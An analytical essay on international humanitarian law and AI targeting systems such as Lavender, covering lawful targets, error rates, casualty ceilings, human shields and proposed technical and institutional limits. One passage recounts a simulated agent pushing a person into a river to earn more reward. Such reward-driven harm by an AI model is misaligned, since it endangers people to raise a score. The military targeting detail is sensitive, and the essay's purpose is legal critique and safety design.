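According to the ICRC, only combatants, fighters, military objectives and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities may be directly targeted. Being close to such a person is not enough. Whether a target's associates may be directly targeted depends on what they belong to or what they are doing.

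| Person | Usual legal status | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|
| Bodyguard in Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Member of the armed forces | Yes, unless he has surrendered or is out of action |
| Civilian driving ammunition to a firing position | Civilian taking a direct part | Yes, during the journey |
| Civilian driving ammunition from a factory to a port | Civilian | No, though the truck may be |
| Wife, brother or child of a fighter | Civilian | No, unless they take a direct part or are fighters themselves |
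| Police officer | Civilian | No, unless the police are part of the armed forces or the officer joins the fighting |
| Civil defence worker | Civilian with special protection | No |

The treaty does not define direct participation. In guidance published in 2009, which Andersin discusses, the ICRC set three conditions. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or forces, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected things. It must cause that harm directly, and the person must do it to support one side against the other. The example of the two ammunition drivers comes from this guidance. The second driver also helps the war effort, but too many steps separate the journey from any fighting for it to count as direct participation.

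A commander's civilian driver is a harder case. Israel's Supreme Court counted someone who drives fighters to or from the place of the hostilities as a direct participant. That would cover a driver who takes a commander to the front, but probably not one who takes him home. The court did not count people who sell fighters food or medicine, or who give them money or general logistical help, as direct participants.

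The ICRC and the United States also disagree about which people in an armed group may be attacked. The ICRC treats people as members only if their continuing role is to take a direct part in hostilities, which leaves out most recruiters, fundraisers and cooks. The United States gives more weight to membership itself, so it would allow attacks on more people in a group's network. The courier in the earlier examples would usually be a lawful target under the US approach, but under the ICRC's approach his status would depend on whether he regularly carried orders for attacks or only money and letters.

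A person's position in a network does not determine whether they are a lawful target. Leila had the highest betweenness in the invented family, but she would be a lawful target only if she was taking a direct part in the fighting, for example by passing on the location of an enemy patrol.

Civilian or military status also determines whose deaths go into the comparison. The deaths of the Revolutionary Guard members protecting Ali Khamenei do not count as civilian harm, but those of his daughter, his granddaughter and the gardener do. Killing Iran's commander-in-chief and many of its top officers gave the attackers a large military advantage, so seven or eight expected civilian deaths would probably not have been excessive. It is harder to say whether the attackers took all feasible precautions, since nobody has published the reasons for striking when the family was there. Whether the two countries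 had a right to start the war is a separate legal question.

Lavender reportedly marked some police officers as militants. Andersin's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published by the Lieber Institute, argues that widening the definition of a Hamas operative to include police and civil defence workers undermines the principle of distinction. That is right if the army had no better reason to attack them than who employed them. Some police officers may also have belonged to Hamas's military wing, but the army would have needed evidence of that for each officer or for their unit.

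### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. For years the US manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption. The 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Operation Haymaker's reported practice of recording unidentified dead men as enemies reverses the presumption, although the treaty rule governs the decision to attack, not how deaths are recorded afterwards.

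Neither text specifies how probable it must be that someone is a fighter. Requiring certainty would rule out nearly all attacks, while a standard of "more likely than not" would permit an army to be wrong almost half the time. If each of ten separate targets is 90% likely to be a fighter, an officer who approves all ten has about a 65% chance of approving at least one civilian.

Misidentification also distorts the proportionality assessment. A casualty estimate for a strike on a suspected militant usually covers the people around him and assumes he is a fighter. If there is a 10% chance that he is a civilian, the attacker should add 0.1 to the expected civilian deaths, and there is the same chance that killing him will bring no military advantage.

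Wolf argues that checking the name on a target list is not enough, because errors can occur at several earlier points. The first step is deciding which class of people may lawfully be attacked, which Wolf calls legal qualification. Wolf finds no sign that Lavender was used for this step. The next steps are classification, which means deciding who belongs to that class, and location, which means finding the person. Each step needs its own verification, because care in one does not correct a mistake in another. For example, lawyers might establish that a factory is a military objective, but a pilot flying high to avoid gunfire could bomb a similar building nearby.

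In traditional targeting, a soldier often classifies and locates a person in one step, for example by seeing an enemy uniform. Lavender reportedly classified people from their records, and a second program later located them through their phones. If each step were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, only 81% of strikes would be aimed at a militant who was actually there. An accuracy figure for Lavender alone would not include errors in locating people.

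Classification is especially difficult when nobody wears a uniform. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxies that only suggest someone is a target, such as changing phones often. Relying on proxies is not unlawful in itself. Even a uniform is a proxy, because a soldier is a lawful target for belonging to an army, not for wearing its uniform. But a weak proxy needs support from others, and the attacking army has to know how often the combination misidentifies people.

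Measuring that error rate is therefore the first precaution. Knowing the rate also helps to decide which other precautions justify the delay or extra computing time they require. Halving an error rate of 20% would spare 100 people in every 1,000 marked, while halving a rate of 1% would spare five. The law could require the attacker to accept the same delay or computing time in the first case but not in the second. If the error rate is extremely high and the operators do not correct it, Wolf thinks using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

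Wolf also distinguishes two kinds of human review. A reviewer can judge whether the file seems plausible, which takes time and some understanding of the system. A reviewer can also check something the software has not used, as officers did when they listened for a male voice. This second kind of review is quick but catches only certain kinds of error.

Wolf's framework is useful, but it relies heavily on a weighing that the law leaves vague. Two commanders could agree on the error rate, the delay and the number of lives at risk and still disagree about whether a precaution was feasible. An army under pressure to attack quickly may also overstate the burden of every check. A firm minimum, below which nobody may attack, would reduce that risk, but the treaty does not provide one.

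### Whether numbers help or harm judgement

The strongest legal criticism of casualty ceilings is that they can weaken the judgement of the people who use them. The US military's term for such a ceiling was the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that it turns a judgement about a particular case into a fixed number. Commanders may then anchor on that number and adjust too little when the facts change. They may also trust a computer's estimate too readily and, over time, lose the ability to make the assessment without it.

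Dorsey's later article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), traces the habit of putting numbers on such decisions back to the Vietnam War and does not blame AI alone. It argues that commanders must exhaust the duties of constant care and precaution before and during any proportionality assessment. A ceiling on deaths can reverse this order, because an officer who knows that 20 are permitted may stop looking for a way to reduce an estimate of 12.

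Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey draws on, is more concerned with how software changes the way commanders reason. Woodcock distinguishes systems that recommend a decision from systems that supply information for one. In Woodcock's view, a system that predicts whether a strike would be proportionate is unfit for the purpose because it compares the new case with patterns in old ones. The law requires a commander to consider the specific attack and its circumstances, and to appreciate what it means to take a life.

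Woodcock also worries about systems that only supply information, because they can be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions and their users may not know why. For example, an officer comparing an occupancy estimate in Gaza with the limit might not know how the estimate was made. This objection is weaker than the one to recommendations, since maps and informants also influence a commander and can also be wrong. It is a good reason to test such systems and show their margins of error, but not necessarily to do without them.

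The main defence of ceilings is that they only determine who may approve a strike. Geoffrey Corn, a retired US Army lawyer, has argued that the US cut-off was never meant to define how much harm was lawful. On this view, a strike can be lawful or unlawful whether it falls above or below the ceiling.

That fairly describes the rule as written. In practice, the defence depends on how high the ceiling is and whether officers ever refuse strikes below it. If they almost never do, the ceiling serves as permission for any strike below it.

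Andersin argues convincingly that a preset limit on civilian deaths can't determine whether a strike is proportionate, because proportionality depends on whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Ten civilian deaths might be acceptable in a strike that stops a rocket about to hit a city, but they would clearly be excessive in a strike on a clerk. Andersin adds that the commander stays responsible for the assessment even when the software's estimate is wrong.

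But judgement without numbers can be inconsistent. Andersin cites a 2020 experiment by Daniel Statman and colleagues, in which legal and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life. If trained people disagree that much about the same case, a family's survival may depend on who is on duty. A low ceiling at least limits the worst decisions. Researchers could test Dorsey's concern about anchoring by giving officers identical cases with different ceilings and comparing what they approve.

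### The argument from human shields

Israel and its supporters often argue that Hamas is to blame for many civilian deaths because it fights from among civilians. The law does place duties on the side under attack. Article 51(7) forbids using civilians to shield military objectives, and Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing such objectives in densely populated areas.

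Some lawyers would give less weight to the deaths of human shields when judging proportionality. They argue that if every shielded civilian counts in full, an armed group can protect a rocket store by keeping families on top of it, and so benefit legally from a war crime.

The incentive is real, but the treaty does not support the conclusion. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. People whom an armed group forces to stay have done nothing to lose their protection. Even when they are counted in full, a large enough military advantage can still justify attacking the rocket store. The first edition of the US manual excluded human shields from the proportionality assessment, but a 2016 revision included them unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

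People who choose to act as human shields are a more difficult case. Israel's Supreme Court considered them direct participants in hostilities. The ICRC would generally agree only if they physically obstruct an attack, for example by blocking infantry from crossing a bridge. Standing on a roof does not physically stop a bomb, and an attacker in an aircraft can seldom tell whether the people there chose to be there.

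The argument is much stronger for tunnels under hospitals and apartment blocks than for junior fighters' homes. Living at home with a fighter does not make his family human shields unless he or his group uses their presence to deter an attack.

Fixed ceilings on expected civilian deaths can worsen the problem of human shields. If an armed group learns that officers may not approve a strike expected to kill more than 20 civilians, it knows roughly how many people to keep in a building. The group has no such number to rely on when commanders weigh each target's importance instead.

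## Proposals for limiting what targeting systems optimise

Officers described a fixed ceiling on expected deaths in Gaza, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several other limits. Some would change what the software scores or which plans it may choose, while others would change how militaries reward and check the people who use it.

The earlier example of three ways to strike the same man helps to compare the technical proposals. Option A has a 0.9 probability of success and 4 expected civilian deaths. Option B has a 0.6 probability of success and 0.3 expected deaths, and option C has a 0.85 probability and 10 expected deaths. A planner who scores only the probability of success picks A.

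### Leaving relationships out of the score

Developers could remove relational data, such as calls and shared chat groups, before training a model that scores people. A militant's cousin would then no longer get a higher score just for calling him. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from hiring, where an employer may not want a classifier to use an applicant's ethnicity.

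A model can still infer some of the removed information from the data that remain. Suppose 40% of listed militants' phones spend the night near one of 20 cell towers, compared with 8% of other people's. The model will treat a night near those towers as evidence of membership, because it is five times as common among listed militants. A militant's relatives often live in his building, so their scores will rise again even though the model no longer has records of whom they call.

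Testers can measure how much relational information has returned by comparing the scores of militants' civilian relatives with those of other civilians. They need the relational data for this comparison, so withholding the data from the model is better than destroying them.

Some links are also good evidence of involvement in the fighting. A man who takes a call from a rocket crew before every launch is probably working with them. If removing such links makes the model less accurate and headquarters still wants 100 names a day, more of the people named will be civilians.

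Because the man is already a target, exclusion would affect the choice between the three options only if it also covered the data used to find him. If option A relied on data from his wife's phone, and its chance of success fell to 0.5 without that data, a planner who scored only success would switch to option C, which is expected to kill 10 civilians instead of 4.

Human Rights Watch proposes a broader limit in its 2026 paper on military AI. It says that systems that contribute to the use of force should not use data that is unreliable or was gathered in ways that infringe human rights, and that militaries should not reuse data outside the legitimate purpose it was collected for. This would probably rule out much bulk phone surveillance. But without data on a family, military staff can't estimate how many of its members are at home. A narrower rule could forbid using relatives' data to identify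 or locate a target but still allow using it to estimate harm.

### Choosing the least harmful of similar options

When several military objectives offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to choose the one whose attack is expected to cause the least danger to civilians. Software could apply the same idea to any set of plans by finding the highest score, keeping every plan that scores within a fixed margin of it, and selecting the least harmful of those.

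This rule rewards a plan for staying well below the limit, which a ceiling does not. In the earlier example of two plans worth 100 and 99, a margin of one point is enough to select the second, which kills nobody.

For the strike on the man, a margin of 0.05 keeps A and C and selects A. The margin has to reach 0.3 before the rule selects B, and the treaty does not specify how close two advantages must be to count as similar. (Strictly, A and B are two ways of striking one target, so the duty to choose the least harmful means and methods applies to them instead. It leaves the same question open.)

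The rule also does not account for how much harm a small sacrifice would prevent. With a margin of 0.2, it would reject B even if A were expected to kill 400 people. A penalty for each death would account for this.

Planners could also get around the rule. Someone who preferred A could raise its estimated chance of success enough to put the other plans outside the margin. The software can choose only among the plans it is given, so if staff enter five different times for bombing a man's house, it can select the least harmful time but not an alternative to bombing the house.

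### Giving credit only for permitted routes to success

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive to cause harm instead of penalising the harm. Designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do damage by manipulating it. They then score each action as if the delicate part were in the state it would have been in under some default action.

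Let a be the action, ā the default action (such as not striking), Z(a) the delicate part of the world as it would be after a, and U the score.

Ordinary objective: choose a to maximise the expected value of U(a, Z(a)).

Path-specific objective: choose a to maximise the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)).

Z(ā) is the same whichever action the system chooses. The system therefore cannot raise its score by changing Z, which removes its control incentive on Z.

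In one simulation, an agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 for reaching it by a short path that a person is blocking. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. When the designers mark the person's position as delicate, they score the agent as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

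Something similar could apply to the Israeli strikes on high-rises. Suppose that destroying an armed group's office is worth 2 points, and that pressure from angry residents who have lost their homes is worth another 5. Bringing down the tower scores 7, while a small bomb that destroys only the office scores 2. If the designers mark the residents' situation as delicate, the pressure earns no points. Both plans then score 2, so the planner has no incentive either to destroy the homes or to spare them.

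The three-option example gives the same result.

| Objective | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success plus 0.01 per expected death | 0.94 | 0.603 | 0.95 | C |
| The same, with deaths marked as delicate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 | A |
| Success minus 0.10 per expected death, with deaths marked as delicate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 | A |
| Success with deaths marked as delicate, minus a separate 0.10 per expected death | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.15 | B |

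The objective in the second row removes the reward for killing but doesn't penalise four deaths. The method in the third row scores every plan as if nobody had died, so it also cancels a penalty that the designers wanted to keep. The designers have to put that penalty outside the path-specific part, as in the last row.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives a general form for such a penalty. An agent maximises U − λh, where h is the harm its action causes and λ is the weight the designers give to avoiding harm. The measure leaves out losses that would have occurred whatever the agent did. This is sensible for a doctor treating a dying patient, but two army units planning to bomb a family's house could each argue that the other would have killed the family anyway.

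Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. Users' tastes were not stable in their simulated news service. The method slowed the drift in tastes with little loss of accuracy, but tastes drifted even when the service recommended articles at random, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. People near an exploding bomb are extremely vulnerable to side effects, so the method also needs a penalty for harming them.

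Designers would also need a causal diagram of the war and a forecast of Z under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot measure these effects over several steps without further assumptions. But even a poor forecast removes the incentive as long as it does not depend on the action chosen, though it may still put the plans in the wrong order. Someone also has to decide whom to include in Z. A civilian courier would be included and a courier who is a fighter would be left out, so mistaking a civilian courier for a fighter would restore the reward for killing him.

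### Writing the law into software

The best-known early attempt to put the law of war into software was the "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, the American roboticist who led the work, published a book in 2009 on governing lethal robots. He hoped such robots might one day behave more ethically than human soldiers.

The governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. It blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition, such as one against damaging hospitals, and any attack that the robot's orders do not require. For any other attack, it starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least collateral damage. It moves to a less effective weapon only if the damage would still exceed a limit, which rises with the importance of the target.

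In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

If A uses the more effective weapon, the governor would choose A if four deaths were within the limit for that target, and B only if they were not. So once an attack has passed the prohibitions, the choice of weapon works like a casualty limit that rises with the target's rank. The limits in the prototype were hypothetical, and the design assumed that software would be able to tell soldiers from civilians reliably, which is most of the difficulty when people don't wear uniforms.

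*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a system that encodes more of the law. The system first removes unlawful targets, then estimates the military advantage and civilian harm of each remaining plan. A plan must pass a test based on Article 57(3), a proportionality test and a test for minimising harm. It must also meet the commander's goals and comply with weapons treaties. The system ranks the plans that meet all these requirements by military advantage.

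All three plans pass the Article 57(3) test, because it rejects a plan only if a less harmful one has exactly the same advantage, and estimates of advantage are rarely identical. The test for minimising harm is much stricter and keeps only the plan with the highest ratio of advantage to harm. The ratio is 0.225 for A, 2 for B and 0.085 for C, so B is the only plan left for the final ranking.

Ranking plans by ratio can favour one that is very unlikely to succeed. An option D with a 0.05 probability of success and 0.005 expected deaths would have a ratio of 10, so B would fail the test for minimising harm. If the commander requires at least a 0.5 probability of success, D would then fail too, and the system would find no permissible attack. Applying the commander's requirement first would fix this.

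More basically, the published proportionality formula does not match its explanation. Zurek and colleagues explain that the test should reject attacks whose harm is excessive relative to their military advantage. But the formula passes a plan if its advantage is no greater than a coefficient times its score for civilian well-being. For a given amount of harm, a plan therefore becomes less likely to pass as its military advantage increases. This is presumably a slip and easy to correct, but a military lawyer who read only the explanation would miss it.

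Zurek and colleagues think it is easier to balance an attack's advantage against its harm than to estimate them. They suggest making these estimates with formulas or with models trained on people's ratings. Commanders would remain responsible for the attack and could choose to delegate only some of the tests, such as the one for minimising harm.

### A simulated proportionality assessment

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated an officer and an AI system assessing a planned cyberattack together. The attack would disable a coastal city's air defences for an hour so that aircraft could get through, but it might also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping.

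The simulation tracks six quantities, including the officer's expertise, the AI system's competence, trust between them and the authority delegated to the system. Most starting values lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and all are invented. Authority changes at a rate of 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty, which is 0.18 at the start. Trust and authority rise at first, then collapse. The proportionality score is positive for 44% of the hour, which Maathuis and Cools treat as a legal failure that requires the team to delay, abandon or replan the attack.

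The 44% is not evidence of how often a real attack would be lawful. In the simulation, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI system has, so the score falls when the officer stops trusting the software, even though nothing has changed at the hospital or in the air defences. The law also does not assess an attack by the share of an hour in which a score is positive. The published workload equation seems to have a sign reversed, because it lowers the officer's workload when he does more of the work by hand.

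Maathuis and Cools wrote the behaviour they expected, such as withdrawing authority when uncertainty is high, into the model's equations, and they consider the model effective because it reproduces that behaviour. The simulation can show what follows from a set of assumptions, and changing the starting values one at a time would reveal which matter most. It doesn't compare different attacks, so it could not be used to choose between A and B.

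### Whether proportionality can be a formula

Many lawyers object that no formula can capture proportionality, because military advantage and human life have no common unit. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that developers rarely build in safeguards for proportionality assessments and collateral damage estimates, and that building them in is arguably not technically possible.

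This seems too strong for damage estimates, which militaries already produce with software, sometimes badly. It is more convincing for proportionality, since even Zurek and colleagues accept that reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to bomb a hotel where the enemy's high command was meeting.

The reply is that existing systems already contain a formula, whether or not anyone chose it. A planner who picks A over B accepts about 12 civilian deaths for each additional success. Under a ceiling of 20, the first 20 expected deaths carry no weight and the next one is decisive. Defenders of the US casualty cut-off value say that it only determined who could approve a strike, but Drinkall uses it to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm when testing language models.

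The reply is right about how these systems work, but it does not show that any particular formula is lawful. The two positions are compatible if software may use a formula to reject plans but never to approve them. An officer would then still have to judge any attack that an overly lenient formula let through, though an overly strict one would make the military give up some lawful attacks.

The main danger is that officers will treat a plan that satisfies the formula as already approved. A military could test for this by adding fictitious plans that satisfy the formula but are plainly excessive to the queue, and counting how many its officers refuse.

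### Rules for units and officers

A headquarters can undo any of these technical limits by changing a threshold or a margin, so other proposals concern the organisation.

One proposal is to judge units by verified results instead of the number of targets they produce or strike. Suppose a unit bombs 100 houses and the target is absent from 30 of them. If officers checked each location again just before the strike, they might have time for only 90 strikes, with the target absent from 9. Strikes would fall from 100 to 90, but targets hit would rise from 70 to 81. The unit has a reason to make the extra check only if it is judged by targets hit.

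Human Rights Watch's 2026 recommendations do not include this change. Ukraine has adopted part of it by giving drone units points only for hits that reviewers confirm on video. In Gaza, by contrast, the Israeli army reportedly stopped checking whether strikes on junior operatives had killed them.

Verified results must also include civilian deaths. Otherwise a unit that hits 81 men and kills 800 relatives will look better than one that hits 70 and kills nobody else. Someone outside the unit should also classify the dead, because a unit that records unidentified men as enemies can make almost any strike look successful.

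The proposal to separate the people who produce targets from those who approve them mostly repeats existing rules, such as those for US target boards and the Israeli requirement that two officers confirm a leader's location. This separation achieves little if both groups answer to a commander who wants more strikes. The approving officers need a different measure of success and some evidence that the people who produced the targets did not use.

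Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations that Human Rights Watch co-founded, wants states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within its users' cognitive capacities. Its proposal, as Human Rights Watch presents it, does not set a minimum review time. At 15 minutes per person, 100 officers working eight hours a day would need less than 12 days to review the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked. But officers could easily meet a minimum time by rereading the same file. Requiring them to record one piece of evidence that the software had not used would be harder to get around.

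### Audits and disclosure

Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common practices for testing, auditing and reviewing targeting systems, including reviews after attacks. Assaad and Dorsey want developers to make systems explainable and auditable from the design stage. They also want repeated legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but a single review can't cover software that changes after deployment or, like Maven, is put to a new use.

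Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed a formal Article 36 review, because the main problem was how the army used them. If so, auditors would need to inspect the software and also track the thresholds, the demands for targets and the error rate over time. An auditor who checked a sample of Lavender's results at one threshold would learn little about the people it marked after officers lowered the threshold.

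Governments that buy targeting systems may depend on the seller for this information. Arguello's *Executive Summary* (2026) therefore proposes pre-purchase checks, auditability and incident reporting, and lists five governance questions to ask before signing a contract. A government can refuse to sign if the seller won't provide the records, but it has much less leverage once its forces rely on the system.

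Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also call for immediate disclosure of the role AI plays in the use of force and of its effects on civilians. Militaries would first have to keep records of this, which the US military apparently did not do for the 2024 strike in Iraq that Airwars investigated. Adding a line to each strike file that names the software used would take very little effort, and investigators could read it even if the public could not. Militaries have sometimes disclosed less instead, as when US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates for Somalia in 2025.

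The same groups want a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. This is the most demanding of the proposals, and its effect depends largely on what counts as a "basis". It would clearly forbid bombing people on a ranked list without further evidence. But the Israeli military already describes Lavender as a database that analysts consult, so it could claim to comply without changing anything.

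### A pause after grave civilian harm

Hudson proposes a narrower rule for the United States, borrowed from software companies that stop releasing new features when a service fails too often. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's part in the attack. Hudson notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when there are doubts about their reliability, safety or compliance with the law.

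The United States has not adopted such a rule. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence target development and strike recommendations. Hudson wrote in July 2026 that the bill did not provide for an automatic pause or guarantee a public answer.

After the school strike in Minab, US forces could have paused strikes only on sites whose files relied on old images, until someone had looked at recent ones, and continued with the rest. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, when most of the campaign was still to come.

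The rule needs to define "grave", because otherwise a commander under pressure will find that no incident qualifies. An enemy might also fabricate evidence to stop an effective system, so the rule should require credible evidence and suspend only comparable missions. The greater risk, it seems to me, is that real evidence goes uncollected, because a unit has a reason not to look for dead civilians if finding them would halt its work. People outside the unit must therefore be able to trigger the pause.

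### The cost in speed and lives

Militaries value these systems largely for their speed. Human Rights Watch describes a British trial of a targeting network called ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. The army presented it as a way to cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes, and so help double the army's lethality. A compulsory 15-minute review could undo much of that gain.

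Commanders also raise the serious objection that limits lead to more deaths, because a target who escapes may kill people later. In the three-option example, if all lives count equally, choosing A over B saves lives overall only if each man who escaped would go on to kill more than about 12 people.

A crew preparing to fire rockets at a crowded city might do that, but few junior fighters asleep at home would. The objection is therefore a better argument for exempting immediate threats than for removing the limits. Israel's reported order of November 2023 made a similar distinction, setting a lower ceiling for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

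An exception for urgent cases gives a unit that wants to avoid review a reason to call every target urgent. Officers would have to record why a target could not wait, and someone would have to check a sample of those reasons afterwards.

### How states have responded

Governments discussed military AI at the UN in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly convened the exchanges so that states could share views on opportunities, challenges, proposed rules and next steps. The office would then write a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The meeting was for discussion only, so no state had to accept or reject a moratorium, an audit or a pause.

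*Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, urged states to begin work on a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and strictly regulate others. It also argued that human rights law applies to military AI in peace and war, including while developers are building it. If states accepted this, that law's limits on data collection would apply long before anyone proposed a strike.

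*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an assessment from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, says the exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum. It warns that this will be difficult because existing initiatives are fragmented and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

Even fairly mild commitments have won limited support. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states represented at a 2026 conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a list of non-binding recommendations. The recommendations asked governments to assess risks in more detail and to document decisions so that others could trace who was accountable.

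In October the UN announced another initiative on the military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement that left open whether any future rules would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Lavender and Maven reportedly recommend targets and leave the strike to an officer. Software that works this way is not an autonomous weapon, so any rules from those talks would probably not cover it.
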